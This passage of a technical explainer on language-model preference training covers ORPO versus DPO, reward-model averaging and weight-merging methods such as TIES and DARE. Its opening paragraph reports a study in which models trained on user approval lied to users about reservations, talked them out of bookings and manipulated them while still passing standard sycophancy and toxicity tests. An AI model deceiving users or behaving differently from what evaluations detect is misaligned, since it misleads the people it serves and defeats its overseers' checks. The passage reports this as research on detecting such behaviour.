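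Their attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about reservations and began talking users out of making them. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and adding safety data improved their scores without removing the behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that a developer who trains on user approval needs to inspect the model's replies to the kinds of users and prompts it was trained on, because general tests may never trigger the behaviour.

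## Combining fine-tuning and preference training in one stage (ORPO)

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single run, without a reference model. The argument was that SFT has an unwanted side effect, which a small extra penalty can correct. Later experiments support ORPO's way of comparing two answers but count against combining the two stages.

### The side effect of SFT

The SFT loss has no term for rejected answers. The chosen and rejected answers to a prompt usually share a topic, vocabulary and format, so training a model on the chosen answer also makes it more likely to write the rejected one.

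Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the chosen responses in the HH-RLHF dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose together, and the rejected responses sometimes became more likely than the chosen ones.

ORPO's penalty has a precedent in unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty to the loss when a model gives a high probability to unwanted tokens, such as words it has just used. In unlikelihood training, someone has to define the unwanted tokens for each purpose. ORPO takes them from the rejected answer, so the penalty adapts to each prompt.

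### The loss

ORPO works with the average log-probability per token. Turning that average back into a probability gives P, the typical probability of a token in the answer:

P(y) = e^( log-probability of y / number of tokens in y )

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ log σ( log[ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] )

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second is the preference term, weighted by λ. It has the same form as the DPO loss but uses each answer's log odds instead of its implicit reward.

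Using odds instead of probabilities would be pointless without the averaging. The better answer in the running example has a probability of about 2 in 10 quadrillion, so dividing it by 1 minus itself to get the odds changes almost nothing. Odds differ noticeably from probabilities only when the probabilities are fairly large, as they are for single tokens.

| | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
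| Average log-probability per token | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| P | 0.165 | 0.122 |
| Odds | 0.198 | 0.140 |

The log of the odds ratio is 0.35, and −log σ(0.35) is 0.533. With λ at 0.1, the preference term is about 0.053. The SFT term is 1.8, so the preference term makes up about 3% of the loss.

The size of a term doesn't show how hard it pushes, though. That depends on the gradient, which for the preference term (before multiplying by λ) is

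−δ × [ ∇log P(chosen) / (1 − P(chosen)) − ∇log P(rejected) / (1 − P(rejected)) ]

where δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio). The ORPO paper prints this without the leading minus sign, which would send the updates in the wrong direction. In the example δ is 0.413. After multiplying by λ, the preference term pushes the better answer's average log-probability up with a strength of 0.050 and the worse answer's down with a strength of 0.047. The SFT term pushes the better answer up with a strength of 1. The total push towards the better answer is thus about 22 times as strong as the push away from the worse one.

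A signal this gentle may not be enough to make the rejected answers less likely, because the SFT term keeps raising them indirectly. Hong and colleagues saw exactly this when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ:

- At 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, the rejected ones did not become less likely, and the two stayed close together.
- At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
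- At 1.0, both became less likely, but the rejected ones fell further.

The last result resembles DPO's likelihood displacement, even though ORPO has an SFT term that should prevent it. The model trained at 1.0 also did worse than the one at 0.1 on extraction, maths and reasoning questions, but better on open-ended ones such as role-play. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for their best-known models, so those models learned mostly by imitation.

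### What the factor 1/(1 − P) does

Dividing by 1 − P amplifies the gradient more when P is high, since 1/(1 − P) is 1.1 when P is 0.1, 2 when P is 0.5 and 10 when P is 0.9. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that it amplifies the gradient when P is low. When both probabilities are low, the factor is close to 1 and the odds ratio behaves much like a plain ratio.

The factor is also offset by δ, which shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. If the rejected answer stays at 0.122 while the chosen one climbs from 0.165 to 0.5 and then 0.9, the push on the chosen answer (again before multiplying by λ) falls from 0.50 to 0.24 and then 0.15 instead of accelerating. But if the chosen answer stays at 0.165 and the rejected one is at 0.9, the push against the rejected answer reaches 9.8, compared with 0.47 in the example. The factor's main effect is therefore to push hard against a rejected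 answer that the model finds very likely. This is sensible, but it isn't the effect the paper describes.

### Why odds and not a plain ratio

DPO uses ratios of probabilities, and ORPO could have used P(chosen)/P(rejected) instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected answers too much while the model is still learning to answer. They drew 50,000 pairs of random probabilities and showed that the log odds ratio spreads over a wider range than the log probability ratio, so a smaller difference between the two answers' probabilities gives the same reduction in the loss.

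Suppose the chosen answer has a P of 0.5 and the target log ratio is 2. The rejected answer's P has to fall to 0.068 with a plain ratio, but only to 0.119 with an odds ratio. This advantage depends on the chosen answer's P being fairly high. At 0.165, the two targets are nearly the same, 0.022 and 0.026. The simulation drew probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so it included many more high values than a model produces early in training.

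In an experiment on UltraFeedback, training with a plain probability ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of rejected responses below −4 per token, or a typical token probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. This is fair evidence that the odds version is milder, but the experiment did not compare the quality of the answers.

### The original results

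For their controlled comparison, Hong and colleagues trained OPT models of three sizes and scored the responses with a reward model built on OPT-1.3B. The table shows how often ORPO's responses scored higher.

| Dataset and model size | ORPO preferred to SFT | To SFT, then DPO | To SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125 million parameters | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF, 350 million | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
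| HH-RLHF, 1.3 billion | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 125 million | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback, 350 million | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3 billion | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

DPO beat ORPO with the smallest model, and ORPO beat DPO with the largest. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with scale, but the trend covers only three small models. PPO was at a disadvantage because it was trained against a 350-million-parameter reward model but judged by a different, larger one. The training budgets also differed. ORPO could run for up to ten passes over the data, with the best checkpoint kept, while the DPO models had one pass of SFT and up to three of DPO.

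The better-known scores come from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an OpenAI model. The first version uses answers from the older text-davinci-003, and the second uses answers from GPT-4.

| Base model and training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion), SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's own RLHF chat version | 71.3% | 5.0% |
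| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO (Zephyr beta) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on a cleaned dataset | 91.4% | 12.2% |

The Mistral comparison is close. The ORPO model trained on the ordinary version of UltraFeedback trailed Zephyr by 2.7 points on the first test and led it by 0.3 on the second. The standard errors are about 1 point, so even the cleaned-data model's lead could be due to chance. Still, matching Zephyr with one training run on one dataset was a good result for early 2024.

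Hong and colleagues trained their own DPO version of Llama 2 for comparison, but left it out of the results because its outputs were too poor to evaluate. They took this as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. A faulty baseline seems a more likely explanation, because other researchers had no such trouble training Llama 2 with DPO. The stated learning rate for DPO was 0.000005, ten times the usual rate, which alone might have ruined the model. The same setting may also explain why DPO improved Phi-2 so little.

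ORPO models also gave less varied answers to the same prompt than DPO models did. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For Phi-2, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. Answers to different prompts averaged 0.52 with ORPO and 0.60 with DPO, so ORPO's answers were more specific to the prompt. The differences were in the same direction for Llama 2, but the DPO model in that comparison appears to be the one with unusable outputs.

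### One stage against two

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested ORPO's central claim. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and used its chosen responses for any SFT, so the two-stage models saw no extra text. The single-stage runs made one or two passes over the data, roughly as much training as one pass of SFT plus one of preference training. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts.

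| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Single-stage ORPO more than doubled the score of SFT, so the method works. But moving SFT into its own stage added another 9.3 points and brought ORPO level with DPO. The model in the third row had also been through SFT first, yet it did no better than the single-stage model because the SFT term stayed in the loss. Trying to imitate and compare at the same time therefore holds ORPO back. This may also help explain why ORPO did poorly in the KTO experiments, which started it from an SFT model.

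Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected beforehand that the SFT term was redundant. Writing out the preference term (with λ at 1) gives

−log P(chosen) − log(1 − P(rejected)) + log[ P(chosen)(1 − P(rejected)) + P(rejected)(1 − P(chosen)) ]

The first part is the SFT loss again. In the running example the three parts are 1.80, 0.13 and −1.40, which add up to 0.53 as before. The third part also depends on the chosen answer and cancels about half of the first part's pull towards it. The preference term therefore pulls the model towards the chosen answer about half as hard as SFT does.

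Learning rates are another possible explanation. The two-stage runs used 0.000006 for SFT and no more than 0.000001 for the preference stage. A single-stage run has to use one rate for both, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only rates suited to SFT for it.

Their search may have been slightly unfair to the single-stage version, because the best λ was 1.0, the highest of the four values they tried, and a higher one might have done better. But a best λ of 1.0 already conflicts with the original paper's claim that a minor penalty is enough.

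The separate SFT stage can be small. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 conversations and then applied each preference loss. With 5% to 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of their score with the full dataset. No method that started from the raw pretrained model caught up with those that started from an SFT model. Skipping SFT therefore saves a developer perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 examples, which is little compared with the quality lost.

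### A beta for ORPO

The original ORPO loss has no beta because there is no reference model to stay close to. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta that multiplies the log odds ratio inside the sigmoid. It controls how quickly the preference signal fades as the model comes to favor the chosen answer more strongly over the rejected one. With a beta of 0.5 in the running example, the signal starts out about half as strong as in the original loss, but once the log odds ratio reaches 3, it is nearly twice as strong as the original loss would give at that point.

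Tuning beta raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points on summaries of Reddit posts and by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. It also gave ORPO the same number of adjustable settings as the competing methods, allowing a fair comparison.

### Odds ratio against reference ratio

After separating SFT and adding beta, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared ORPO's preference term with DPO, five DPO variants and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), another single-stage method that they converted in the same way. For most methods they tried at least six values of beta and up to four learning rates. The losses differ in whether they score an answer by its odds or by the ratio of its probability to the reference model's, and in whether they are pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the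 rejected score down separately.

The maths column gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B over six tests with checkable answers. The other columns are for Llama models.

| Loss | Type | Score based on | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Reference ratio | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Reference ratio | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
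| SimPO | Pairwise | Probability alone | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Odds | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Odds | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

Using odds instead of a ratio to a reference model made little difference. ORPO's lead over DPO with the 8-billion-parameter model is within the margin of error, and the two tied on maths. Gaikwad used algebra to reach a related conclusion about ORPO and SimPO, which also averages over tokens and uses no reference model. He puts them in the same class because, for any given model and pair of answers, both methods score the same answer higher. This classification leaves out ORPO's SFT term and the size of the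 updates, which can still make training runs differ.

A reference model seems to make tuning easier. Averaged over its three best settings, ORPO scored 25.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with the larger Llama model and DPO scored 26.2, but ORPO's scores varied about three times as much. ORPO's top score of 28.3 depended on finding the right combination of settings.

### Pairwise against pointwise losses

Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, and the average gap was 5.1 points. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" were assigned to the eight losses at random, this would happen once in 70 times. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was only half a point. On maths, it was about 1.5 points at 14 billion parameters and smaller at 7 billion.

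Cal-DPO doesn't fit this grouping neatly, because its loss has a pairwise term as well as pointwise ones. A cleaner test is to keep the score fixed and change only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. The pairwise ORPO and the pointwise ASFT both use odds, and ORPO scored 7.4 points higher. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this test on maths with two scores from other methods. The pairwise version scored higher both times, by 2.4 and 0.9 points with the 14-billion-parameter model.

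They attribute the difference to what they call prompt bias. A model gives both answers high scores on some prompts, perhaps because the question is easy, and low scores on others. Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one 2. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between them, so it would be the same if the scores were 0.5 and −0.5. ASFT's pointwise loss is 2.18 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so training pushes the model to lower both scores, although this does nothing to improve the ranking. A model with limited capacity uses some of it on this shift.

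In a small simulation with artificial data, the two types of loss were equally accurate without prompt bias. With bias, pairwise losses did better in medium-sized networks, and the gap disappeared in very small and larger ones. This fits the Llama results. Summarising Reddit posts was easy enough that models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, while general instructions were hard for the smaller model whatever the loss. The gap appeared in cases of intermediate difficulty. But the explanation remains a hypothesis for real language models, where measurements of prompt bias were clear only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

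Gorbatovski and colleagues don't define or test KTO, which also scores answers one at a time, but one of their losses, APO-Zero, is very close to it. If a developer splits pairs into good and bad examples, gives both equal weight and fixes KTO's reference point at zero, the KTO loss becomes the APO-Zero loss plus a constant. APO-Zero scored 3.7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the larger Llama, which is a reason to prefer a pairwise loss when the data consists of clean pairs. This result doesn't measure the effect of KTO's moving reference point, and it doesn't apply to feedback that never came in pairs, which a pairwise loss can't use.

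### What is left of the case for one stage

An independent comparison also found that single-stage ORPO did worse than DPO. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 7B on two small preference datasets and Mistral 7B on one of them. The DPO models had three passes of SFT and one of DPO, while the ORPO models had four passes of ORPO. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers against GPT-4's. ORPO's length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 were 21.5%, 24.2% and 21.1% in the three set-ups, and DPO's were 31.0%, 32.8% and 29.5%. The settings were fixed in advance, so neither method was at its best. The datasets had only about 7,000 pairs each, which weakens the case that ORPO is the better choice when data is scarce.

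ORPO did better than DPO when many labels were wrong in a simulated-robot task, where a four-legged walker had to learn from preference pairs to move without using one of its legs. DPO earned more reward with clean labels and with 10% of the labels reversed, but with 30% reversed, ORPO earned 1,953 and DPO 1,519. Plain SFT earned even more, 2,049, so ORPO's advantage seems to come from its SFT term and not from its way of comparing answers. Whether this carries over to language models is unknown.

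Alfano and colleagues also found a better way to use a single run, which is to start with almost pure SFT and shift the weight to a pairwise preference loss late in training. In the most successful version, the preference loss has less than 1% of the weight halfway through the run, 50% after three-quarters and 95% after nine-tenths. This version had the highest unadjusted win rate in all three set-ups, at 35.4%, 39.4% and 41.6%, compared with 30.7%, 37.9% and 32.8% for DPO. With the length adjustment, it beat DPO in two of the three, by about one percentage point each time. This agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues' findings, because the model still learns to answer before it learns to compare, even though the run is continuous.

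The original single-stage loss needs only one training run and one set of settings, and it clearly beats SFT alone, which may be enough for a quick first model. It also needs two passes through a model for each pair where DPO needs four, though storing the reference model's log-probabilities avoids most of DPO's extra computation. Training without a reference model doesn't require combining the stages. The version of ORPO that matched DPO on both chat and maths in 2026 also had no reference model, but it ran after a separate SFT stage and left out the SFT term.

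## How trained models are merged

Merging uses no preference labels, so a merged model can reflect people's preferences only if at least one of its parent models learned them through RLHF, DPO or another method. Averaging two models that have only been through SFT, for example, adds no information about which of two answers people prefer.

Merging finished models is attractive because it needs no further training, can be done without GPUs, and produces a model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. An ensemble, the older way to combine models, runs every model separately and averages their outputs, so the compute it needs grows with each model added.

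### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a useless one. For example, a network with two hidden units can return its input unchanged. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and responds only to positive inputs. The second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1 and responds only to negative inputs. Swapping the units gives another network that computes the same function, but averaging the two networks' weights sets all four to zero, so the result outputs zero for every input.

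A layer with *n* hidden units has *n*! possible orderings, so two networks trained from scratch almost certainly won't have their units in the same order. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model keep its unit order, so a given weight plays much the same role in all of them.

Even then, the loss could rise somewhere between the two models. The loss barrier measures this along a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

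barrier = highest loss on the line − the higher of the two models' own losses

If the models have losses of 1.0 and 1.1 and the worst point between them has a loss of 1.6, the barrier is 0.5. Researchers call two models linearly mode-connected when the barrier is close to zero. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model often meet this condition, because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much damage averaging can do:

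loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L / 8) × (distance between the models)²

L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the two models' weights quadruples the possible increase in loss from averaging them. The actual result can be much better than this limit, and the averaged model can even have a lower loss than both parent models if they sit on opposite sides of the same valley. Nobody has fully explained why the valley stays wide enough for language models fine-tuned on quite different tasks.

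### When averaging fails

Averaging models weight by weight requires them to share both an architecture and their pretraining. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) notes that linear connectivity breaks down for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. For example, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B are candidates for merging, but a Llama and a Qwen of similar size are not.

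Fine-tuning the parent models for too long or at too high a learning rate can also make the merged model worse. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the merged model's error into two parts. The first, the error left over from imperfect training, shrinks as each parent trains for longer. The second, the gap between results on training data and on new data, can grow in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the learning rate. With more fine-tuning, the merged model therefore improves at first and then gets worse, although each parent may still be improving at its own task. Experiments with thousands of fine-tuned image classifiers followed this pattern, but they didn't include language models.

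Merging is also riskier when the parents were trained with very different learning rates, or when there are many parents trained for unrelated tasks. The parents' training may then have changed the same weight in opposite directions, which researchers call interference.

### Interpolating between two checkpoints

The simplest merge mixes two checkpoints, often the reference model and the aligned model that came from it:

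merged weights = (1 − α) × reference weights + α × aligned weights

An alpha of 0 gives the reference model, and an alpha of 1 gives the aligned model. The formula averages the models' weights, which doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. In the running example, the better answer has a log-probability of −40 under the reference model and −36 under the trained policy, but a merge with an alpha of 0.5 won't necessarily give it −38.

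No formula gives the best alpha in advance, so developers try several values and test each merged model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* with pretrained models and their official instruction-tuned versions. For the larger Gemma 3 models, the best alpha was around 0.4 to 0.5 on tasks such as MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, and accuracy changed smoothly on either side of that range. Results for smaller models were more erratic, which makes choosing alpha riskier. The best value also depends on the model and the test. With Llama 3.1 8B, the merge at 0.9 scored higher than both parents on BIG-Bench Hard, and the merge at 0.7 did so on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

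A developer who tests many settings and reports the best result will overstate the benefit of merging unless the final score comes from questions that weren't used to choose the settings. *DARTS* (2026) tested more than 124 configurations for merging three Llama 2 models, including 60 versions of one method and only 5 of another. It then kept each method's best benchmark score, which gave the method with 60 versions many more chances of a lucky result.

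The test should also match the purpose of the merge. Moving alpha towards 0 weakens the effects of preference training, and a knowledge benchmark may not show this.

### Averaging several runs

A developer who fine-tunes a model many times, perhaps while searching for good settings, normally keeps the best run and discards the rest. A model soup averages them instead. A uniform soup includes every run with equal weight. A greedy soup starts with one model and considers the others in turn, keeping a new one only if it lowers the loss on held-out data. If the soup already contains k models, the test is whether

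loss( (k × soup + new model) / (k + 1) ) < loss( soup )

If the soup already contains three models, the candidate gets a weight of one-quarter. The greedy version needs only one test per candidate, and it consistently beat both the uniform soup and the best single model in the original image-classification experiments from 2022. Its weakness is that it relies on the held-out data resembling the prompts the model will receive in use.

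### Task vectors

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made instead of the full weights. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the base model it started from. The merged model is

merged weights = base weights + λ × ( task vector 1 + task vector 2 + … )

With *n* models and λ set to 1/*n*, this is the same as a uniform soup. A larger λ applies the changes more strongly. Developers can also subtract a task vector, for instance by fine-tuning a model on toxic text and then subtracting the resulting change from the base model's weights. Like other forms of merging, subtraction adds no preference signal, because the direction to avoid comes from whoever chose the toxic text.

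Suppose a model has two weights, 1.0 and 0.5. Fine-tuning on one task changes them by (0.4, −0.2), and fine-tuning on another changes them by (−0.2, −0.2). Both tasks lower the second weight by the same amount, but they move the first in opposite directions. Averaging the changes gives (0.1, −0.2), which keeps only a quarter of the first task's increase to the first weight.

*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method for handling such conflicts. TIES first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero because they are probably noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. In the version described in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), it finally averages only the changes with that sign.

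If no change is small enough to trim, the changes to the first weight add up to +0.2, so the elected sign is positive. Only the first model's change of +0.4 has that sign, so it is kept in full. Both changes to the second weight are −0.2, so their average is −0.2. The merged task vector is (0.4, −0.2). The first weight therefore rises to 1.4 in the merged model, as it did in the first model, even though the second model had lowered it to 0.8.

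DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets each change in the task vectors to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p at 0.9, it keeps about one change in ten and multiplies it by 10. In the example, with p at 0.5, DARE might drop the first model's first change and the second model's second change. The task vectors become (0, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0), and their average is (−0.2, −0.2). The opposite draw would give an average of (0.4, −0.2). Over all possible draws, the result averages (0.1, −0.2), the same as without DARE. The hope is that in a model with billions of weights, the remaining changes from different models rarely fall on the same weight. *Souper-Model* (2025) points out that this relies on most of the changes being unnecessary.

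Averaging also shortens task vectors. The average of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) addresses this by following an arc between the vectors instead of a straight line. The midpoint of the arc points in the same direction as the average but is 1.41 times as long for vectors at right angles. For the two vectors in the example, which are 108 degrees apart, it is 1.71 times as long.

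| Method | Change to the base weights | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.1, −0.2) | (1.1, 0.3) |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (0.2, −0.4) | (1.2, 0.1) |
| TIES, nothing trimmed | (0.4, −0.2) | (1.4, 0.3) |
| DARE then average, first draw above | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| SLERP, halfway | (0.17, −0.34) | (1.17, 0.16) |

### Going past the aligned model

Alpha in the interpolation formula can also be greater than 1, which is called extrapolation. If alignment raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, an alpha of 1.5 raises it to 1.6. Extrapolation assumes that training changed the weights in a good direction but stopped too early. It uses no labels or rewards to check the extra change, so it also amplifies any bad behavior that training introduced.

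The evidence on scales above 1 is mixed. Song and Zheng cite a 2025 study in which extrapolation kept improving performance, while Hu and colleagues found that such scales damaged their models so badly that they excluded them from the main experiments. *AR-MAP* (2026) applied task vectors from ordinary language models to models that generate text by diffusion. A scale of 4 worked better than 2 or 7 with TIES, but performance had already collapsed at 2 with DARE. This setting is unusual because the receiving model works differently from the one that was trained, but the results suggest that a scale that works with one merging method may badly damage a model with another.

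### Which methods hold up as more models are added

Theory supports TIES and DARE. Li and colleagues prove that thinning out task vectors tightens their upper bound on the merged model's error, because it reduces the conflict between tasks. Tests on language models give the two methods less support. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) notes that plain averaging can beat a combination of DARE and TIES, depending on the models and settings.

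In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) ran the broadest of these tests. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without checking that the versions suited one another. They merged 2 to 12 versions at a time and measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Model Stock chooses how far to move from the base model based on how closely the merged versions agree. TSV-Merge and Iso-C combine the main directions of change in each layer instead of individual weights. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

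| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest of these methods, was the only one whose gains grew substantially as models were added. The gain was still only about a point, but it didn't come from one excellent model, since a typical fine-tuned model scored 1.11 points below its base.

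The table also shows two ways a merge can fail. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights several times further from the base than the other methods did, and accuracy fell as the number of parents grew. TIES and Model Stock produced models that worked but barely differed from the base, a failure that a developer would miss by checking only that the merged model still works.

The settings may partly explain the TIES result. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of changes, divided by the total number of models instead of the number that agreed, and then multiplied by 0.1. In the two-weight example, the division alone would turn the 0.4 into 0.2. They chose the scale in preliminary tests, so larger values presumably did worse, but at that strength TIES could hardly move far from the base. It is also unclear whether their task arithmetic added or averaged the task vectors. The formula adds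 them at full strength, but the discussion describes the effect as averaging. If the software did average them, the winning method was a uniform soup.

The merged models are also compared with the best fine-tuned version of each base, but those figures can't all be right, because 75% of the individual versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen are reported to beat the best one. The comparison with the base model is more reliable, but it measures knowledge and reasoning without a chat format, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the merged model's answers.

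Larger models seem to merge better, according to Song and Zheng, with lower barriers and less loss of each parent's abilities. They also cite a 2024 study that merged discarded checkpoints of around 100 billion parameters by searching for the best weight for each. The reason size helps is unknown, but larger models may have more room for different changes to coexist.

### Averaging reward models

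Merging can also take place inside RLHF. Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM) to reduce over-optimisation. They train several reward models on the same preference pairs, average the models' weights, and run reinforcement learning against the result. They make the models differ by varying the data order and settings such as the learning rate, and by starting from different checkpoints of one SFT run.

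Averaging the models' scores instead of their weights would also cancel some individual mistakes, but it requires running every reward model on every response. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights also filters out noise better. In a simplified two-layer network, a feature learned by a fraction p of the reward models is scaled by p when their scores are averaged, but by p² when their weights are averaged, because the averaging applies in both layers. If 90% of the models learn to reward accuracy and 10% learn to reward an accidental pattern in the data, the ratio between the two features is 9 to 1 with averaged scores and 81 to 1 with averaged weights.

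They tested the prediction by reversing 25% of the training labels. Averaging the reward models' weights reproduced fewer of the false labels than averaging their scores, and was slightly more accurate on summaries from new models. With clean labels, the single and averaged reward models were all within a percentage point of one another in accuracy on new summaries.

The effect on the policy was much larger. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed over-optimisation further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate. The judge was PaLM 2 L, which had also labelled the training pairs, so the result shows that WARM captured PaLM 2 L's preferences more faithfully but doesn't show whether people would agree.

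WARM can't remove a bias that all the reward models share. If they all score long summaries too highly, so will their average. WARM also loses the disagreement between ensemble members, which can indicate that a response is unfamiliar. Ramé and colleagues suggest extending the idea to DPO, where the policy also serves as the reward model, so averaging policies would average reward models too.

### Averaging policies

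Weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP) aim to earn more reward for a given amount of drift from the SFT model. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use three kinds of merging to do this:

1. During reinforcement learning, a moving average of the policy's own weights replaces the fixed reference model. After each step, the new average is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the current policy. After 100 steps the starting weights still make up 37% of it, so the penalty is strict at first and gradually loosens.
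2. They train two policies this way on the same prompts in different orders, then combine their task vectors with SLERP, layer by layer. The task vectors turned out to be nearly at right angles, which is where ordinary averaging shortens them noticeably.
3. They interpolate from the merged policy back towards the starting model. The usual setting moves only 30% of the way from the start to the merged policy, and the result becomes the starting point for the next round.

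With a beta of 0.1 and a fixed reference model, the reward for Gemma 7B stalled at about −0.62. Cutting beta to 0.01 raised the maximum to −0.46. The moving average at a beta of 0.1 let the policy go further, and merging then improved the trade-off between reward and drift again.

Policies were scored in side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, earning 0.5 points for a "slightly better" answer and 1 for a "better" one. The policy trained with only the moving average scored 0.07. One full round of WARP scored 0.13 and three rounds 0.18, after which the scores stopped improving. The third-round model solved 66.8% of GSM8K maths problems, against 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the released model came from a different training run.

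Three rounds of WARP take six reinforcement-learning runs and 46,000 training steps in total, about five times as many as a single run of 9,000. Ramé and colleagues didn't compare the final model with a single policy given the same amount of training. One reward model supplied all of the preference signal for every run, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that it was reliable only while the policy stayed close to its SFT starting point.

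## What merging does for alignment and for safety

Merging can recover some of the ability a model loses in alignment training. It also lets a developer adjust the balance between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness without another training run. Merging is less dependable for safety, because it can restore refusals that later fine-tuning weakened but can also weaken refusals the original models had.

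### Recovering ability lost in alignment

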